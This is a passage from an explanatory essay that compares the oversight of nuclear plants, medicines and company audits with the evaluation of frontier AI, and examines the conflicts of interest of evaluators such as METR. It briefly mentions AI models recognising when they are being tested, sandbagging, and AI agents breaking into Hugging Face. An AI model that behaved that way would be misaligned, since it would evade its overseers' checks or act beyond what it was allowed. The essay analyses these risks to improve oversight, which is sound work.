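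INPO has no legal power to close a plant or fine its owner. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it relies on peer pressure instead. INPO shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know it is badly run. Those peers care because they expect that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public and the regulator against all of them. They would also share the cost, since federal law can charge every reactor owner more than $150 million per reactor after a large accident.

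Insurance also puts pressure on the utilities. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a utility money even if the public never hears of it.

The public usually doesn't see INPO's inspection reports on nuclear plants. INPO argues that staff talk more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The NRC can read the reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let it withhold such material from a campaign group. Confidentiality may well make the inspections more honest, but it also keeps local residents from finding out what the best-informed inspectors think of a nearby plant.

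INPO's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania became much more effective after the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered a shutdown. INPO then told the owner's directors bluntly that the company's management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left.

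American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. They produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, a rough sign of better operation, since plants with frequent faults are often shut down. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every plant belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group, and outsiders can't see its ratings. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that selling plants to competitive companies raised their output by about 10%.

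Inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it during their visits.

INPO is the closest precedent for Musk's proposal that AI companies test one another's models. Nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers when they founded INPO, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies had more secrets to protect from each other. AI companies have even more. Like the utilities, they have a reason to prevent accidents at other companies, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all, but a company might also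 hope to gain customers from a rival's accident.

### Testing medicines

A drug company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals before asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, and an ethics board agrees, phase 1 can begin. A few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can study doses and side effects. In phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 may involve several thousand patients, who are usually assigned at random to either the drug or a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo or an existing drug. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group.

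The company that runs and pays for these trials has a strong interest in a good result. The main protection is that it must name the primary outcome, such as deaths within a year, and the statistical test in advance. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever looked best. If those outcomes were independent, a useless drug tested at a 5% significance threshold would have a 64% chance of appearing to succeed on at least one.

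Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found evidence that this matters in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Researchers started to register their primary outcomes in advance in 2000, and 57% of the trials published before then reported a benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other things changed too, including the standard of ordinary care, but such a large fall suggests that some of the earlier successes weren't real.

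The FDA receives the data on individual patients, reanalyses them and inspects some of the trial sites. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists on difficult decisions. The committee questions the company and the FDA's staff in public, then holds a non-binding vote. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the agency disagreed with its advisers after 22% of 376 meetings, and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases.

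The best-known exception is Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In 2020, ten of the eleven FDA advisers who reviewed it rejected the main evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the next year anyway because it cleared a protein from the brain that might be connected with the disease. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen later discontinued the drug. AI evaluators face the same problem of relying on an indirect measure when they use a score on a biology quiz to estimate the danger of a real attack.

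Testing continues after approval because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that strikes one in 5,000. Doctors and companies report suspected harms, and the FDA searches health records for patterns. The agency can demand new studies, add warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 32% were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or safety alert. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

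### Do fees make the regulator careless?

In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the agency charge companies fees in return for committing to faster reviews. The FDA now aims to finish most standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six, not counting an initial filing period. The full fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees pay for around two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

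The US General Accounting Office (2002), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the money to hire more reviewers.

The effect on safety is less clear. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with other drugs. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. So few drugs are withdrawn that the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. But Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline.

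By contrast, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If they are right, the fees did more good than harm, even if the deadlines caused some mistakes.

The evidence counts more against deadlines than against fees. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't seek US approval from a more lenient regulator. A tax-funded regulator with the same deadlines would probably make the same mistakes. It is more worrying that the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, because companies then help decide how their regulator spends its time.

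### Where AI differs

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plants | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled theory of failure | Strong for structures and engines, weaker for software and pilots | Strong for equipment, weaker for people and shared causes | Incomplete, but trials can work without one | None yet |
| Stable product | Yes, with occasional variants | Yes, for decades | Yes, a fixed formula | No, developers change models every few months or faster |
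| Measurable harm | Yes, crashes are public | Accidents are very rare, near misses are countable | Common harms show up in trials, rare ones after sale | Some incidents, but no record of the worst harms |
| Public expertise | Large, with gaps at the FAA's Boeing office | Large, with inspectors at every site | Large, with staff who reanalyse company data | Small, with most experts at the companies |
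| Power to refuse approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier models need no approval before release in the US or EU |

Medicine is the most encouraging comparison for the problem in the first row. Doctors used many drugs successfully before anyone knew how they worked, because a trial measures what happens to patients whether or not anyone can explain it. Researchers can do something similar with AI by asking novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with a model's help and half without. But trials can only measure harms that occur fairly often and fairly soon, and researchers cannot randomly assign whole countries to be exposed to a dangerous model.

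Committing to outcomes in advance would be easy and inexpensive for AI developers to copy. A developer could publish its tests and pass marks before training a model, which would make it harder to dismiss a bad score afterwards.

The second row is a bigger obstacle. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in one year. A review on aviation's timetable would approve models only after they were obsolete. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, reviewing the system again after a major release or incident, and monitoring the rest automatically. This approach could still fail, since aviation regulators had years to examine the MAX, a single modified aircraft, and missed the combined effect of its changes.

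Unlike an aircraft or a medicine, an AI model may also learn to recognise when it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended it. Neither the FAA nor the FDA has had to solve that problem. A manufacturer can cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests, but investigators could then look for the responsible code in the software.

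Independent accident investigation would transfer well to AI. It doesn't require a settled theory, and its findings could help build one. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and set the scope of its inquiries. By contrast, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigators saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. But aviation became safe partly by learning from thousands of deaths, and this method would be intolerable if a single AI accident could kill millions. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft has a limit. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, and might then need stricter rules than he now proposes.

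The history of medicine suggests that a regulator should have the power to block AI models even before the science is better, although some people conclude the opposite from the table. Congress first gave the FDA the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The British test of streptomycin for tuberculosis that made randomised trials famous came ten years later. The FDA's early decisions relied heavily on judgement, and some were surely wrong, but its power to refuse drugs gave companies a reason to produce better evidence.

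## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

A company that dislikes its private auditor can usually hire another one, whereas a drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't seek US approval from a more lenient agency. The company and the auditor both know before the audit starts that the auditor can be replaced, so this can influence the report even if nobody mentions it.

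Suppose an auditor finds a fault and can either report it or shade the report, which means leaving the fault out or playing it down. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a probability q that the client will leave and take away future fees worth F. If the auditor shades the report, there is a probability p that someone will find out and impose a penalty P, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report when

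q × F > p × P.

As an invented example, suppose an honest report carries a 50% risk of losing the auditor $2 million in fees, an expected loss of $1 million, while a shaded report risks a $10 million penalty. If the chance of the penalty is 5%, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the auditor expects to lose less by shading the report. At 20%, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the honest report has the lower expected loss. The two options break even at 10%.

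Now suppose a regulator assigns auditors at random. The client can't dismiss the auditor, and the auditor's next job doesn't depend on this report. The expected loss of fees falls to zero, so even a 5% chance of the penalty makes an honest report the more profitable choice. But a client could still offer a bribe, and an auditor could still save money by skipping the work, so somebody has to check the auditors too.

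Real auditors care about more than money, but they can deceive themselves. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, penalties may be less effective than the formula implies, because auditors can't correct a bias they haven't noticed.

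### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. The scheme had some sensible safeguards. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and it could lose that certification for a false report.

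Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

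Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants still audited under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The colleges found that 59% were. Many of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

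| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

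Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to clean up. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

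The researchers tested their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if no one back-checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they weren't assigned at random.

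In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong. Companies can therefore still pay for audits without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear about payment. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar those with financial or family ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to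 later guidelines. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, so the boards may struggle to act even on honest audits.

### Bond ratings, smog checks and factory audits

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, the difference disappeared.

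S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as we would expect from the incentive calculation.

But a higher rating may also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. He attributes this to the better access to private information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer. Both studies could be right, since an agency could learn more about its clients and still rate them slightly too generously.

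Investors who pay for credit ratings can also bias them, for instance because they already own the bond and want its price to rise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards what a paying investor wants, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

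In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The garage hopes the driver will come back for repairs, which can be worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

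Several details suggest that the garages were competing on leniency. Competition had no such effect at test stations that served only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, because those stations had no customers to lose. Competition had a clear effect on tests of cars built from 1996 to 2000, which were easier to manipulate, and almost none on tests of newer cars. New garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

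Drivers sometimes pay for leniency directly. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of car owners in Mexico City paid about $20 to get around the emissions test.

Large brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same auditor had visited before, and when the team had less training or experience. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody repeated the inspections. Factories that pay for their own audits may really have fewer violations, and a factory may improve between an auditor's visits. But the pattern fits the other studies and suggests that incompetence, like conflicts of interest, can hide problems.

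### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial kind. Around 300,000 women had received PIP implants by March 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory and uncovered the fraud.

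TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The firm's main job was to check PIP's quality system, and it didn't test the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The firm maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

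Fear of losing a client probably explains little of this failure, because PIP can't have been an important customer for a firm as large as TÜV Rheinland. But manufacturers' freedom to choose their certifier was a problem elsewhere in the system. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a notified body prepared to approve it.

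The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and if it withdraws an application, the notified body must tell the others. This makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier, although manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier.

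The stricter rules also led to a shortage of notified bodies. Authorities reassessed them all, and many left the market or failed to qualify in time. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because of this shortage.

### Enron and the reform of company audits

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped to design. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting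 that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on that one client. An audit firm and the person who signs its report can therefore have different incentives.

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk of losing the firm hadn't ensured an honest audit, perhaps because the people making the decisions thought a collapse very unlikely.

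The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 changed auditors' incentives in several ways. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them, so bad audits are more likely to be discovered. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which reduced the income they could lose by displeasing a client. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires and pays the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

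The PCAOB's later inspections show that many audits are still poor. In 34% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2021, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the PCAOB picks many audits for their higher risk, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. The Big Four did better, at 20% in 2024.

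Some evidence suggests that inspections help. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. The auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

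Auditors can also cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and it improved its files on some of those audits before the inspectors came. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

### Why UL has lasted

Company-paid testing can work for a long time. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical products in 1894 with money from fire insurers, and manufacturers later took over the cost. According to Brundage and colleagues, UL's mark now appears on 22 billion products a year.

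UL has thousands of clients, so it can fail one without losing much income. Insurers, shops and building inspectors rely on its mark, and they would stop if products carrying it kept catching fire. A lenient test might please one manufacturer but make the mark less valuable to all the others. UL's tests are repeatable, so a rival laboratory or a journalist can buy the same product and check the result. UL inspectors also make unannounced factory visits to check whether products still match the ones they tested. The US government accredits testing laboratories and requires their approval for many kinds of workplace equipment.

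Even so, a determined company can cheat UL. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had deceptively obtained UL approval for many of its circuit breakers, millions of which were already in people's homes.

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that keep UL honest. An auditor would have perhaps six large clients and no agreed standard to test against. If UL approved faulty toasters, insurers could count the small fires that resulted, but a lenient AI auditor might keep its reputation until a catastrophe.

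### Who pays the AI evaluators, and who picks them?

Most private AI evaluators get their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. These organisations are small. In January 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Governments fund other evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the largest of these, with about £66 million a year.

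The main thing these evaluators stand to lose may be access rather than money. METR took no fee for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but its work still depends on AI companies giving it access. For an evaluator like this, F in the incentive calculation is mostly the value of seeing the next model, and q is the chance that a harsh report will end that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that the need for future access may put implicit pressure on assessors to soften their findings. Public funding doesn't remove this pressure, since a company can also turn away a government institute, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain in September. Only a legal right of access would protect an evaluator from losing it.

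Developers usually choose their own evaluators. Under the White House accord, the six signatories will hire their own external auditors, and Desai points out that two signatories could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Some auditors will also have other business with their clients. Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, also sells services that help businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership announced in 2025. The sums may be small relative to Accenture's total revenue, but Enron's fees were also a small share of Andersen's revenue.

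Evaluators' contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know what most evaluators may publish. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and that it is usually unclear whether those testers may discuss their work. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is probably more than most evaluators get, because a company that forbids its evaluators to speak has little reason to publicise it.

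Evaluators may also have too little time. Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. As with the cheap audits in Gujarat, the conditions of the job may prevent a thorough check even if everyone involved is honest.

Several proposed laws would create licensed private verifiers for AI. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, and prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to improve their technical standards, and it may, because developers want competent auditors who work fast. But developers also want to pass, and New York's garages show that competition can make inspections more lenient. A licensing body would have to revoke lenient verifiers' licences often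 enough to deter verifiers from using leniency to win business.

### Can companies pay without choosing?

There are good reasons to let AI companies pay for their audits. They have the money, and their payments can grow with the industry without a legislature having to approve a budget. It also seems fair for the companies that profit from a risky product, rather than taxpayers or charities, to pay to check it. Private auditors can offer salaries that government agencies can't match. And if Bonsall is right about bond ratings, a direct contract may help an auditor learn things that a company would not tell an outsider.

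Most of these advantages would remain if companies paid but someone else chose the auditor, as in Gujarat. A regulator could charge each frontier developer a fixed levy and use the money to assign auditors from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues mention several options, including levies, regulator-run pools, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence about how well they work.

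Random assignment would be harder for AI than for textile plants. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of them specialise in a single risk, such as biological weapons. A new auditor would also need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complicated. The regulator could randomly assign an auditor for three years, for example, and let the company object only on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest. The pool of auditors would also need protection from industry control, which would let developers choose their auditors again, and from political pressure if a government agency ran it.

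Back-checks might be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, and a second team can repeat a sample of the tests months later. The regulator could then pay auditors partly for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would work for test scores and for claims such as whether a classifier was on, but not for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. These judgements also leave the most room for the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe. The pollution auditors who invented readings knew what they were doing, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who sincerely convince themselves of a favourable view.

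AI companies could adopt one rule from financial auditing immediately. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. The departing auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. A developer that followed the same rule could still dismiss an evaluator for an honest report, but it would have to publicly disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements with the evaluator.

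## Can AI experts be impartial?

Even if a regulator assigned AI evaluators at random and paid them from a levy, they could still be biased. An evaluator might hope to work for the developer next year, be married to one of its directors, or have argued for a decade that AI will probably end in disaster.

### Jobs, shares and access

The prospect of a future job can make an evaluator more lenient or tougher, depending on what the future employer wants. Credit analysts often go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found mostly the reverse,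 as lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had tended to be tougher. A law firm wants someone who has won hard cases, whereas a company that sells bonds benefits from a friendly analyst. AI companies might want either kind of evaluator, because a researcher who finds the worst flaw in a model is an attractive hire unless the finding embarrassed the company.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. Evaluators who follow it must state whether any of their staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has an offer to start there next month. One member of the METR team that assessed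 Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR's checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which the checklist did not require.

Past jobs can also go undisclosed. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, expects authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

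Shares are easier to handle because people can sell them, and Anthropic already wants evaluators who hold none of its own. Financial ties to a rival are harder to handle. In November OpenAI announced Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public suggests Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

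Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to the next model, and declaring that dependence doesn't remove it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But if a company doesn't invite an evaluator back, it can always give another reason for the decision.

### The dispute over METR

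These worries became a public dispute in September 2026, after Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

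METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a fair answer to the narrow charge, because there was not yet a board seat to disclose. A rule that covered pending as well as current appointments would handle such cases better.

METR has stricter funding rules than many charities. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. He also points out that Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, financed a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. He suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits he can't prove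 it, and this is the weakest part of his case.

Gyges's comparison with accountants is much stronger. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

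AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), a study of how the US National Institutes of Health awards grants, provides some evidence for this kind of defence. Reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better at judging their quality, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Strict rules against bias could therefore have led to worse decisions. However, a mistaken verdict on a frontier model could do far more harm than a mistaken grant, which wastes some research money. Li could also check the reviewers' judgement against how the research turned out, and nobody can yet do that for judgements about catastrophic risk.

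The small-field argument also applies to less of the work than its supporters suggest. Telling whether a model is sandbagging takes rare skill, but an accountant with no ties to the AI field could confirm from the logs that a classifier was on in March. A team could let well-connected specialists run the technical tests and have people without such ties decide what to report about the company. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would be cheap.

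The critics have shown that METR would fail an accountant's test of independence. They haven't pointed to a METR finding that was wrong or softened, and METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks this misses the point, because independence also depends on how a relationship looks from outside. He quotes METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details of a conflict. He also asks readers to imagine the same network of investors, charities and evaluators around BP and Shell. His argument is strongest where the company has redacted the evidence, because readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

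### Shared beliefs and national loyalty

Experts can be biased without having anything to gain. A researcher who entered the field because AI might end humanity will tend to read an ambiguous transcript as a warning, while one who has watched decades of predictions about AI fail will tend to dismiss it. At METR, friendship with a company's staff could make an evaluator lenient, while the belief that AI is extremely dangerous could make the same evaluator harsh. These biases need not cancel out, because an evaluator could be lenient with a company that shares their fears and harsh with its rivals.

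The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest in its 2011 conflict-of-interest policy. It manages opinions by choosing authors with a balance of perspectives. This approach seems right for AI too, because excluding everyone with a firm view on AI risk would mostly leave people who hadn't thought about it.

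National loyalty affects even distinguished judges. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that the court's judges voted for their own countries about 90% of the time. An American expert assessing a leading Chinese model, or a Chinese expert assessing an American one, would face similar pressure and might also risk losing a security clearance.

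The way experts are appointed can reduce or worsen their bias. Eric Zitzewitz's *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006) found that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating favoured their compatriots. The more biased judges were less likely to get Olympic work in ski jumping, where the international federation chose the judges, but more likely to get it in figure skating, where national federations chose them. A country that nominates its own experts to an AI panel has the same temptation as a national skating federation to pick people who will favour it.

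### How far the experts disagree

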